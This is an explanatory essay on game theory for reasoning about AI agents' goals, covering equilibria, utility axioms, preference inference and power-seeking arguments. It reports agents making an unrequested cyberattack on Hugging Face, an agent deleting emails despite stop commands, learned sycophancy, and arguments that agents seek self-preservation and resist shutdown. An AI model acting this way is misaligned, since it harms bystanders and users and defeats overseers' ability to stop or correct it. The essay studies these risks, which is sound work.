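# Game Theory for Reasoning About the Goals and Strategies of AI Agents

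## What is a game, and how is one solved?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The mathematician John von Neumann proved its first major theorem in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games", 1928), and in 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern first formulated the subject in general terms. Economists have since used it to design auctions and job markets, and biologists to explain how animal populations evolve. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI systems increasingly work as agents, which take actions to pursue an objective, among people and other AI systems with objectives of their own. Groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle, according to Hammond, Chan and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

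*Game Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a river crossing to show how a decision changes when its outcome depends on someone else's choice. A traveller can cross by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten people who use the second, and cobras kill one in five who use the third. A traveller who only wants to get across takes the safe bridge. Now suppose he is a fugitive, and an armed hunter on the far bank will shoot him if she is waiting at the bridge he picks. She will expect him at the safe bridge, so perhaps he should risk the rocks. But she can follow that reasoning too, so perhaps he should risk the cobras, except that she can follow that as well. He can no longer choose by ordinary calculation of risks, because the hunter, unlike the rocks and cobras, tries to anticipate his choice.

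### The parts of a game

To describe a game, an analyst lists the players, the actions each can take, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. If the players move at different times or know different things, the description must include that too.

A player is anyone or anything whose choices affect the outcome, and we explain those choices by the player's preferences. Many theorists don't require conscious deliberation, so a bear, a bee, a firm or a country can be a player as well as a person. A program can therefore be one too, but whether an AI system has anything that payoffs could describe is a separate and harder question.

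An action is a single move, and a strategy is a complete plan for what the player does in every situation it may face. In chess, moving a pawn is an action, while a strategy covers every position the rules allow, including those that the player's own earlier moves make impossible. Machine-learning researchers call a strategy a policy.

A payoff, or utility, is a number that ranks an outcome for one player. Often only the order matters, so 3, 2 and 1 describe a ranking of three outcomes as well as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 do. The sizes matter when chance is involved, because the player then has to weigh a small chance of a very good result against a large chance of a fair one. Even then, adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change its choices. The sum of two players' payoffs therefore means little without an assumption about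 how to compare them.

Information is what a player knows when it chooses. Game theorists treat two firms' choices of advertising plans as simultaneous, even if they choose months apart, as long as neither knows the other's plan when choosing its own.

With these parts the fugitive can at least do a sum. Let survival be worth 1 to him and death 0, and suppose he thinks the hunter will wait at the safe bridge with probability 0.5, at the rocky one with probability 0.3 and at the cobras with probability 0.2. His expected payoff from a bridge is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities:

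- Safe bridge: the hunter is elsewhere half the time, so 0.5.
- Rocky bridge: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.
- Cobra bridge: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The cobra bridge is narrowly his best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the others do. But this result depends on the probabilities assumed for the hunter's choice, and she has her own best response to whatever he does. A solution has to account for both best responses at once.

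### The prisoner's dilemma

Some games are easier than the fugitive's because a player can choose well without guessing at all. Suppose two AI agents, A and B, work for different users and send large files over one shared connection. When the line becomes congested, each can slow down until it clears (cooperate) or keep sending at full speed (defect). If both slow down, both suffer a short delay. If neither does, the line clogs and both wait a good deal longer. An agent that keeps sending while the other slows down has no delay at all, and the considerate one waits longest. This adapts an example from Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2009), where the delays are 1, 3, 0 and 4 milliseconds. Scoring the four results from best to worst as 3, 2, 1 and 0 gives this table, with A's payoff first in each cell:

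| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. This holds even if A is unsure what B will do. If B cooperates with probability p, A expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from defecting, so defecting is better by exactly 1 for every value of p. A doesn't need to know B's payoffs either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out about the game in general. B faces the same payoffs as A, so both defect and each gets 1.

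That outcome is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) describes an "announcement test" for checking whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium. It is one if no player would want to reconsider after all the players announced their strategies at the same time. Mutual cooperation fails the test because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If one agent cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator would switch to get 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection passes because an agent that switched alone would drop from 1 to 0.

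Yet both agents prefer 2 to 1. Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient when no alternative makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Mutual defection, where the players end up, is the only one of the table's four cells that is not Pareto efficient. The AI Safety Book's *Game Theory* applies the point to races between AI developers, who might all agree that racing carries a high risk of catastrophe and still race.

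The game takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. A prosecutor offers to free either suspect who confesses while the other stays silent. Both confess, and both serve more time than if they had stayed silent. Talking beforehand, the obvious remedy, does not solve the problem. The prisoners could agree to stay silent, and the two agents could agree to slow down, but nothing enforces either agreement, and a player who believes the other will keep it gains most by breaking it.

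Some kinds of unselfishness are not enough either. The encyclopedia's article on game theory describes two saints, one devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogotá, whose choices about where to direct a donor's money put them in this game. Neither wants anything for herself, but a payoff covers whatever a player cares about, so two players devoted to different good causes can face the same problem as two thieves. This matters for AI agents because an agent may serve its user faithfully and still be in conflict with an agent that serves someone else just as faithfully.

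The order of the payoffs defines the dilemma. A player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. Some definitions also require mutual cooperation to give each player a higher payoff than the average of defecting alone and cooperating alone. Here mutual cooperation gives 2 and the average is 1.5, so two players who met repeatedly could not do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

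### When a player has to be unpredictable

In matching pennies, each player lays down a coin, heads or tails up. Player 1 takes both coins if they match, and player 2 takes both if they differ. Neither player has a dominant strategy, and the game has no equilibrium unless the players randomize.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

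In every cell, one player has lost and would rather have turned their coin over, so no pair of fixed choices passes the announcement test. A pair of strategies can pass if the players choose at random with set probabilities. A strategy of this kind is called a mixed strategy, and one without randomness is called a pure strategy.

Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability q. Player 1 then expects q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, from heads, and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is 0.6, heads is worth 0.2 a round and tails is worth −0.2, so player 1 should show heads every time. The two payoffs are equal only when q = 0.5, and then player 1 gains nothing by favoring heads or tails. The same calculation with the roles reversed gives a probability of 0.5 for player 1. When both players show heads with probability 0.5, each has an expected payoff of 0 and neither can improve on it alone, so this is an equilibrium.

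This equilibrium is slightly strange because each player is indifferent between heads and tails, and mixes in those exact proportions to keep the *other* player from gaining an edge. People have disputed whether anyone really chooses this way. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the example of a penalty kick in football, where a kicker who always shoots left soon meets a goalkeeper who always dives that way. They also give other interpretations, in which the probabilities may describe what each player believes about the other, how often each action occurs over many rounds, or what share of a large population takes each action. Mixing is less of a puzzle for software, since a program can draw a random number and act on it.

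Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with a finite number of players, each with a finite number of pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed. His proof maps any set of strategies, one per player, to all the sets in which every player gives a best response to it. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that appears among its own best responses. Nash showed that a mixture of best responses is itself a best response, and that the best responses never jump away abruptly as the strategies shift. Under these two conditions, a theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

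Shoham and Leyton-Brown present a version of the proof that uses a rule a reader can try by hand. For each action that would have earned a player more than their current mixed strategy, the rule adds the gain to that action's probability, then rescales the player's probabilities so that they add up to 1. In matching pennies, if player 1 mixes evenly while player 2 shows heads 60% of the time, heads would earn player 1 an extra 0.2, so its probability goes from 0.5 to 0.7/1.2, or about 0.58. If both players mix evenly, no action would do better, so the rule changes nothing. Strategies that the rule leaves unchanged are an equilibrium, and Brouwer's theorem about continuous functions guarantees that every finite game has such strategies. The proof shows that an equilibrium exists, but not whether actual players would reach it.

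For two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, von Neumann had already proved something stronger. In matching pennies, the best payoff player 1 can guarantee with a pure strategy is −1, because either side of the coin can lose. The lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to with a pure strategy is 1, because player 1 can reply by matching whatever coin is showing. Mixed strategies close this gap. Player 1 can guarantee an average of 0 by tossing the coin, and player 2 can hold player 1 to that average by doing the same. By the minimax theorem, in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest average payoff player 1 can guarantee with mixed strategies equals the lowest that player 2 can hold player 1 to. Game theorists call this payoff the value of the game.

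A strategy that guarantees the value of the game is useful in practice because the player doesn't need a model of its opponent. The guarantee holds whether the opponent is brilliant, careless or mistaken about the rules. It holds even if the opponent knows the probabilities the player uses to choose its move, as long as the opponent can't see which move was chosen before moving.

The fugitive's problem now has an answer, since his survival is the hunter's loss. He should pick his probabilities so that the chance of taking a bridge, multiplied by the chance of surviving its natural dangers, is the same for all three, because the hunter then gains nothing by favouring any of them. He therefore takes the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocky bridge 33% and the cobra bridge 37%, and survives with a probability of about 0.6 wherever she waits. Her best plan is to wait at the safe bridge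 about 40% of the time, at the rocky bridge 34% and at the cobra bridge 26%, which limits his chance of survival to the same 0.6. He uses the cobra bridge most often, although it is the most dangerous, because she watches it least.

### Games played in turns

When players take turns and see each other's moves, a tree shows information that a table leaves out. Suppose a buyer's AI agent is negotiating with a seller's agent over a single item.

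- At the root of the tree the buyer's agent either pays the list price, which ends the game with 1 for the buyer and 2 for the seller, or demands a discount.
- If it demands a discount, the tree continues to a second point, where the seller's agent either agrees (2 for the buyer, 1 for the seller) or walks away (0 for both).

Backward induction solves such a game by working out the last move first. At the second point, the seller's agent would get 1 by agreeing to the discount and 0 by refusing, so it would agree. The buyer's agent foresees this and expects to get 2 by demanding a discount and 1 by paying in full. It therefore demands the discount, and the seller's agent agrees.

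The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the seller plans to walk away from anyone who asks for a discount and the buyer pays the list price. Given the seller's plan, the buyer gets 1 by paying the list price and would get 0 by asking for a discount. Given that the buyer pays the list price, the seller gets 2 and never has to carry out its plan. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. But the seller's threat isn't credible, because if the buyer did ask, the seller would get 1 by giving the discount and 0 by walking away.

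Saylor Academy's *Tackling Multi-person Games* recounts that the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter test in 1965. A subgame is the part of a tree that follows from some point in it, treated as a game of its own. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Each player's plan therefore has to be rational at every point in the tree. The seller's plan to walk away fails this test at the second point, so the discount is the only outcome left. If the seller could bind itself in advance to walking away, that would be a different game with a different tree.

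Backward induction also shows that in the prisoner's dilemma, the two agents on the shared line would defect even if one could see the other's choice before making its own. Suppose A goes first and B watches. If A has cooperated, B gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If A has defected, B gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. B defects in both cases, so A would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and it defects as well.

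Backward induction requires a game that is sure to end and players who know every earlier move when they choose. Even then it can lead to a puzzle, which the encyclopedia's article on game theory takes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. Player I can stop a game or let it go on, player II then has the same choice, and after that player I has one more. With suitable payoffs, player I would stop on the last turn, so player II would stop on the turn before, so backward induction has player I stop at once. But player II only gets a turn if player I has already done something that a rational player would not do. Player II may then no longer assume that player I is rational, in which case player I may have had a good reason to let the game go on. Selten's answer was to allow for a "trembling hand", meaning that a rational player may make a move by mistake. The economist Herbert Gintis instead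 blamed the assumption that each player *knows* the other is rational, which is much stronger than assuming that both are rational. The discount game avoids the puzzle because the buyer only has to predict one choice by the seller, and the seller doesn't have to predict anything.

### Three kinds of game

How far the players' interests agree does a lot to determine what can go wrong between them.

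In a zero-sum game, the players' interests are wholly opposed. Whatever helps one player hurts the other, so no outcome can be worse for both players than another outcome. Two-player poker is the standard example in AI, and *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites two landmark results. Michael Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015 that they had solved two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, and Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported in 2018 that their program Libratus had beaten top professionals at the no-limit version.

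In a common-payoff game, the players' interests are identical. For example, suppose two self-driving cars approach each other on a road without traffic rules, and each must keep to its left or its right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass safely and each gets 1; otherwise, each gets 0. The cars can crash even though their interests are identical, and Hammond and colleagues call this kind of failure miscoordination. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Many games have several equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium alone does not determine which one the players will reach.

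Most dealings between people, firms and AI agents are mixed-motive games, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. The prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken are examples, each with a different tension. Personal AI assistants could face such a game when each works for a different user but all draw on a resource the users share. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that defection may look rational to an assistant aligned purely with its own user, and that such assistants could give many people a powerful means of pursuing their own interest without the norms and concern for reputation that usually restrain them. It also suggests that assistants might mediate between users. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning each agent with the party it serves does not prevent conflict if those parties' interests diverge.

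They also list collusion as a failure. Cooperation can make every player better off and still harm people outside the game. For example, two pricing agents that both keep their prices high are cooperating in the sense of the table above, but their customers pay more.

### When an equilibrium is a prediction

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran the first prisoner's dilemma experiment in January 1950, within days of Nash's paper appearing, because they doubted that equilibrium would predict behaviour well. Two colleagues played the game a hundred times in a row and did not settle into constant defection. Holt and Roth report that people have often managed to cooperate to some degree in many later experiments. Nash objected, in comments on a draft of Flood's report, that a hundred rounds against the same partner is a different game from a single round,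 and that how people play it does not show what would be rational in a single round.

His answer is good but limited. It also shows why the game must be described correctly, since the equilibrium depends on the players, options and payoffs, and an error in any of these can reverse the prediction.

Payoffs are probably the easiest part of a game to get wrong. Suppose each agent on the shared line cares about the other's result as much as its own, so it adds the other's payoff to its own (assuming the two are on a common scale). Mutual cooperation is then worth 4 to each, mutual defection 2, and the two mixed outcomes 3. Cooperation is now dominant. An analyst still using the original table would predict mutual defection, because its payoffs are wrong for these agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore insists that payoffs rest on sound empirical evidence, and it treats attempts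 to "solve" the dilemma by quietly altering them as a change of subject.

Leaving out an option distorts the analysis in a similar way. Suppose each agent can also leave the shared line for a slower private one, and both get 1.5 if either leaves. An agent facing a defector then does better to leave than to defect in return, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Leaving out a player can matter as much. For example, a network operator who throttles anyone sending at full speed during congestion would change both agents' payoffs.

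Even when a game is described correctly, its equilibrium does not always predict how people play. Holt and Roth note that people converge quickly on the equilibrium in some experimental games, while in others it stays a poor guide however long they play. New players often start away from the equilibrium and move towards it as they learn. So it predicts what experienced players do in a stable setting better than it predicts first encounters, and it may or may not predict an AI agent's first encounter with an unfamiliar counterpart. The equilibrium is also useful as advice, because no player has reason to ignore it while the others follow it, and as an agreement, because it needs no enforcement. When people do cooperate against their individual incentives, the equilibrium still explains why their cooperation is fragile.

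An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to list AI agents' options in advance. Agents in an experiment carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the experiment. Nobody had asked them to, so a list of options based on their instructions would have omitted the attack. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) analyses the incident with a branch of game theory for very large numbers of players who each respond to the crowd's overall behaviour. The paper argues that one can intervene on either the agents or the game they are in. It proves that if a certain feature of the environment takes a particular value, no agent ever attacks, whatever its rate of discovery, its exposure to detection or the weight it gives to collective benefit. If the model describes the game correctly, someone could prevent the attack this way without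 first finding out what the agents are like.

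## Can an AI system's goals be written down as payoffs?

A payoff table assumes that each player ranks the possible outcomes and, when chance is involved, that numbers can express how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. Software may not have such preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that payoffs can describe any agent whose preferences meet four conditions. We therefore need to know whether an AI system's choices meet those conditions, and whether payoffs inferred from some of its choices predict the rest.

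### From preferences to numbers

The theorem concerns choices among lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The four conditions, or axioms, are these:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
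- Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if we can give each outcome a payoff such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected payoff.

We can prove this by constructing the payoffs. Suppose a coding agent's best outcome is finishing its task tonight, its worst is wiping the database, and finishing tomorrow is in between. The best outcome gets a payoff of 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, there is some gamble between the best and the worst that the agent likes exactly as much as finishing tomorrow for certain. If that gamble has a 90% chance of finishing tonight, finishing tomorrow gets a payoff of 0.9.

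Suppose the agent must now choose between a 50% chance of finishing tomorrow and a 40% chance of finishing tonight, with a wiped database otherwise. By independence, we can replace "finishing tomorrow" with the gamble the agent likes equally well, which turns the first option into a 45% chance of finishing tonight. The agent should therefore take the first option. Expected payoffs give the same answer, 0.45 against 0.40, so we can predict the agent's choice from one measured indifference before observing it.

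People often violate independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a version of a case from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If the payoff of getting nothing is 0, the first preference means that 0.34 times the payoff of $2,400 is greater than 0.33 times the payoff of $2,500. The second preference means the opposite, so no payoffs fit both. Theorists still disagree about whether these people are making a mistake.

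### The money pump

People don't satisfy the axioms, but the usual argument for expecting an AI system to do so is that an agent that violates them will lose things it values. Suppose an agent rents computing time for its user. It prefers provider A to B because A is faster, B to C because B is more reliable, and C to A because C is more private. It starts with A, and a broker charges one unit for each switch. If each preference is strong enough to be worth the fee, the agent pays one unit to move from A to C, another to move from C to B, and a third to move from B to A. It is then back with A and three units poorer, and the broker can repeat the cycle.

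This version works only on an agent that considers each offer without looking ahead. If the agent knows all three offers in advance, it can work out by backward induction that it would accept the last one, so moving from C to B would mean ending up with A after paying three fees. It prefers C to A, so it pays one fee and keeps C.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a pump that works despite this reply. The broker announces three offers in advance and makes no more once the agent accepts one. The agent can first pay one unit to stay with A. If it declines, it can switch to B for free, and if it declines that too, it can switch to C for free. If it declines all three, it keeps A without paying.

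At the last offer, the agent would take C over A. At the second, it would therefore be choosing between B now and C later, and it would take B. At the first, it is therefore choosing between B and A minus one unit, so it knowingly pays a unit for A, which it could have kept without paying. Because the agent accepts the first offer, the argument avoids the question of what to expect from a player who has already made an irrational move.

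An agent with cyclic preferences would accept a sure loss in at least one possible situation. The AI theorists Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky inspired the bolder argument that sufficiently advanced AI will avoid such losses and therefore act as if it maximised an expected payoff. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects this argument on two grounds. One is that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest risk of some bad outcome, but that is not a guaranteed loss.

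Bales's other reason is that complete immunity to exploitation probably isn't worth the large amount of computation it takes, since a swindler can always lie to the agent instead of looking for a flaw in its preferences. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets. He still accepts that the risk of exploitation may push AI systems closer to maximising an expected payoff, mostly in the situations they are likely to meet.

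Thornley (2023) adds in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on assumptions about how the agent chooses. For instance, an agent with gaps in its ranking can avoid every pump aimed at those gaps if it never picks an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

A different objection is that maximising an expected payoff may not mean much. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues against this objection, but concedes that even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximises a payoff of 1 for doing whatever it in fact does. We could likewise defend the renting agent as rational by saying that it values switching itself. Defenders of the argument reply that training usually grades results, and a system that keeps cycling through the same options gets poor grades. That seems right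 for systems trained on results, but it depends on the training and doesn't follow from the axioms. An analyst who wants payoffs to predict anything has to fix the list of outcomes first, and then test the payoffs on choices that weren't used to fit them.

Developers might also train models directly for coherence. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes penalising a model whenever its answers to made-up choice problems violate axioms of this kind. This method requires no human feedback, but the resulting model could very consistently pursue a goal that nobody wanted.

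### Three things people call a goal

When people talk about an AI system's goal, they may mean any of these:

- the training reward, a score that the training process adjusts the system to increase
- the instruction that a developer or user gives it
- the preferences that its behaviour implies, which are the payoffs that best fit what it does.

The reward used to train an AI system, the instructions it is given and the preferences that fit its behaviour can all differ. Suppose a company trains an assistant with a reward of 1 whenever a human rater approves of its answer. When a user is mistaken, raters approve of agreement 80% of the time and of a correction 50% of the time, so the assistant learns to agree. The company then sells it to a newspaper with the instruction to point out every error. The editors approve of corrections 90% of the time and of agreement 20% of the time, but the assistant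 keeps agreeing. Its behaviour fits a preference for agreement itself, because agreeing violates its instruction and earns less of the approval that training rewarded.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, among the best-documented failures of AI systems. *AI Agents Do Not Play Games. You Do* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts a case in which an agent acted against its user's instructions. Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected an AI agent to her inbox, and it began deleting more than 200 messages. It carried on while she sent stop commands from her phone, so she had to run to her computer to kill the process.

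A payoff table needs the agent's implied preferences, because they predict its choices. The reward and the instruction are only evidence of those preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) similarly warn against mistaking a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, for the values of the model it trains.

### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

Yue's agent may have preferred a clean inbox to obeying commands, or it may have preferred to obey but failed to register the commands. We can't tell which from the deletions alone, because an action depends on what the agent believes as well as on what it prefers.

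Suppose a coding agent can test a program before delivering it. Running the test lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and delivering a bug lowers it by some larger amount, L. The agent skips the test if the probability of a bug times L is less than 1. If we see it skip the test when it puts the probability of a bug at 0.1, any L below 10 explains the choice, so quite different payoffs lead to the same action.

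Inferring an agent's payoffs from its choices is even harder if we don't know its beliefs. A careless agent that puts the loss from a bug at 5 and its probability at 0.1 expects to lose 0.5 by skipping the test. A careful agent that puts the loss at 50 and the probability at 0.01 expects to lose the same amount. If the true probability is 0.1, the careful agent only needs correct information, since it would then expect to lose 5 and would run the test. The careless agent already has the right probability, so telling it the true bug rate won't help. We could tell the two apart by announcing the true rate and watching what they do, but only if we were sure they believed the announcement.

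Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. Any such method has to assume something about how well the agent chooses, because an agent that perfectly maximises a payoff acts exactly like one that perfectly minimises the negative of that payoff, even though the two want opposite things. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much here, since the two explanations differ in length by little more than a minus sign. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity can't settle the matter if the agent may be irrational, so assumptions about the agent have to come from somewhere else. With people, we assume that they make roughly the mistakes we would. It's much less clear that we can assume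 this of a language model.

Xu and colleagues show how a false belief could keep bad behaviour going. In their model, an agent picks whichever account of the world best fits the results of its past actions, then takes the action that is best on that account. Its accounts are misspecified if none of them matches how the world works. For example, they may all treat a user's approval as a sign that an answer was correct. If the agent agrees with a mistaken user and the user approves, the agent takes the approval as evidence that it was right. Agreeing is then its best response to its beliefs, and agreeing keeps producing evidence that seems to confirm them.

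The paper proves that sycophancy can settle into a stable state of this kind or cycle, depending on the rewards. Xu and colleagues conclude from this proof and from experiments on six model families that safe behaviour depends on the agent's starting beliefs, not on the size of the reward. If so, raising the reward for honesty may not make a sycophantic model honest. But a model with accurate beliefs and an unusual preference could behave the same way, so sycophantic behaviour alone doesn't show that their explanation is correct.

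### What language models choose

Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure the implied preferences of 23 language models, 18 of them open-source. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and required the answer "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and counted how often the model picked each outcome.

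They then fitted a payoff to each outcome, with some random variation around an average to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where μ is an outcome's average payoff, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

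Larger models fitted this description better. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle of the kind a money pump exploits, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. Larger models' payoffs for gambles were also closer to the average payoff of the possible results, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-payoff option more than 60% of the time.

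Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers fitted curves to how each model's payoff rose with the number of lives saved in different countries, then used them to calculate how many lives in one country the model would trade for a life in another. By this calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model might deny such preferences if asked directly.

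Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Their results are good evidence that payoffs can summarise a model's answers to this kind of question. But the method may make the preferences look tidier than they are. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't say it has no view, so the completeness of its preferences comes partly from the format. And if a model always answered "A", asking each question with the options in both orders would give an even split, which would look like indifference.

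Wording can matter far more than the order of the options. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tests for this by changing how a prompt describes the results of a medical treatment, for instance as a number of people saved. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in two logically equivalent wordings, and the share choosing the second option was 4.3% with one wording and 68.8% with the other. No single set of payoffs for the outcomes can account for a difference that large. An analyst would need separate payoffs for each wording, and those would be little help in predicting the models' choices under a third.

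Even preferences that are stable in one setting may not carry over to another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted payoffs to the choices of seven models, and these payoffs predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the same models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and translate from Chinese, as entries in a competition. In the prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model ranked this outcome high for half the entries and low for the other half. Three other models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the promise.

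If the fitted payoffs motivated the models, the models should have done better work for the outcomes they ranked high. Entries written for those outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work. When the prompt simply urged them to do well, their entries beat those written without the urging 76.8% of the time. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%.

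When the promised outcome was harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor, so the promise could make a difference. This counts against the explanation that the models had real preferences but didn't act on them because they didn't believe in the sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop may reflect that training rather than any weighing of consequences. The experiment shows that an analyst can't use a model's answers to "which would you prefer?" as its payoffs in a task, but it doesn't show that the models have no goals.

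### Whether anything has to be at stake

Illingworth objects to applying game theory to AI agents at all. He argues that it assumes every player has something to lose, while an AI agent has no preferences, no reputation and no fear of getting things wrong. In a Stanford test he cites, an agent told to buy an iPhone for $500 agreed to pay $900, and only the buyer would have borne the loss.

The standard reply is that payoffs only summarise choices. Economists often use "preference" this way, and none of the four axioms involves fear or desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, and on that view it's debatable whether an AI agent has preferences. But someone who only wants to predict the agent doesn't need to settle that debate. If the agent's choices are regular enough for payoffs to predict new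 ones, the calculations work whether or not it cares about anything.

Illingworth's objection does identify a real mistake, which is to give the agent its owner's payoffs. Suppose the phone was worth $600 to the buyer. Paying $900 is then worth −300 and walking away is worth 0, so an analyst using the buyer's payoffs would predict that the agent walks away. The agent made the deal, perhaps because its choices gave more weight to reaching an agreement than to the price. The same mistake can make a penalty look more effective than it is. A fine deters a human trader who wants to keep the money, but it deters a trading agent only if the agent's choices respond to fines, which the analyst has to test on the agent itself.

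## Why would agents with different goals seek the same means?

An analyst who can't determine an agent's payoffs may still be able to predict some of its behaviour, because some things are useful for almost any goal. Someone saving for a house and someone saving for a boat both want a steady income. An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with another goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones.

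Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual form. Suppose an agent's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more of them if it keeps running, has more computers and keeps the same goal. An agent that only makes paperclips would benefit from the same things, so both agents have reason to seek them even if they feel no fear of death or greed.

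Bostrom also allows for exceptions. Software can copy itself, so an agent may not care whether a particular copy survives as long as something with the same goal survives. An agent may even have a reason to change its goals. If others can inspect them, and it comes to value keeping promises for its own sake, it can make deals that nobody would otherwise offer it.

### A choice with no opponent

The basic argument needs only one player. Suppose an agent can either sign a contract now, which leads to outcome A, or wait and then pick B, C or D. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw a payoff for each outcome independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best of the four, so waiting is better three times in four. The average payoff is 0.5 for signing and 0.75 for waiting, because an agent that waits can pick the highest of three draws.

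We can reach the same answer by counting. Any four different payoffs, say 10, 6, 5 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 goes to A in 6 of these and to B, C or D in the other 18, so waiting is better in 18 of the 24. If waiting kept 99 outcomes open instead of three, it would be better in 99% of assignments. If A is the outcome in which someone switches the agent off, most assignments favour staying on.

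### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extended this kind of counting to agents that make many moves in a row. It used a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning. In this model, the agent is always in one of a finite number of states, its action determines the probabilities of the next state, and each state has a reward.

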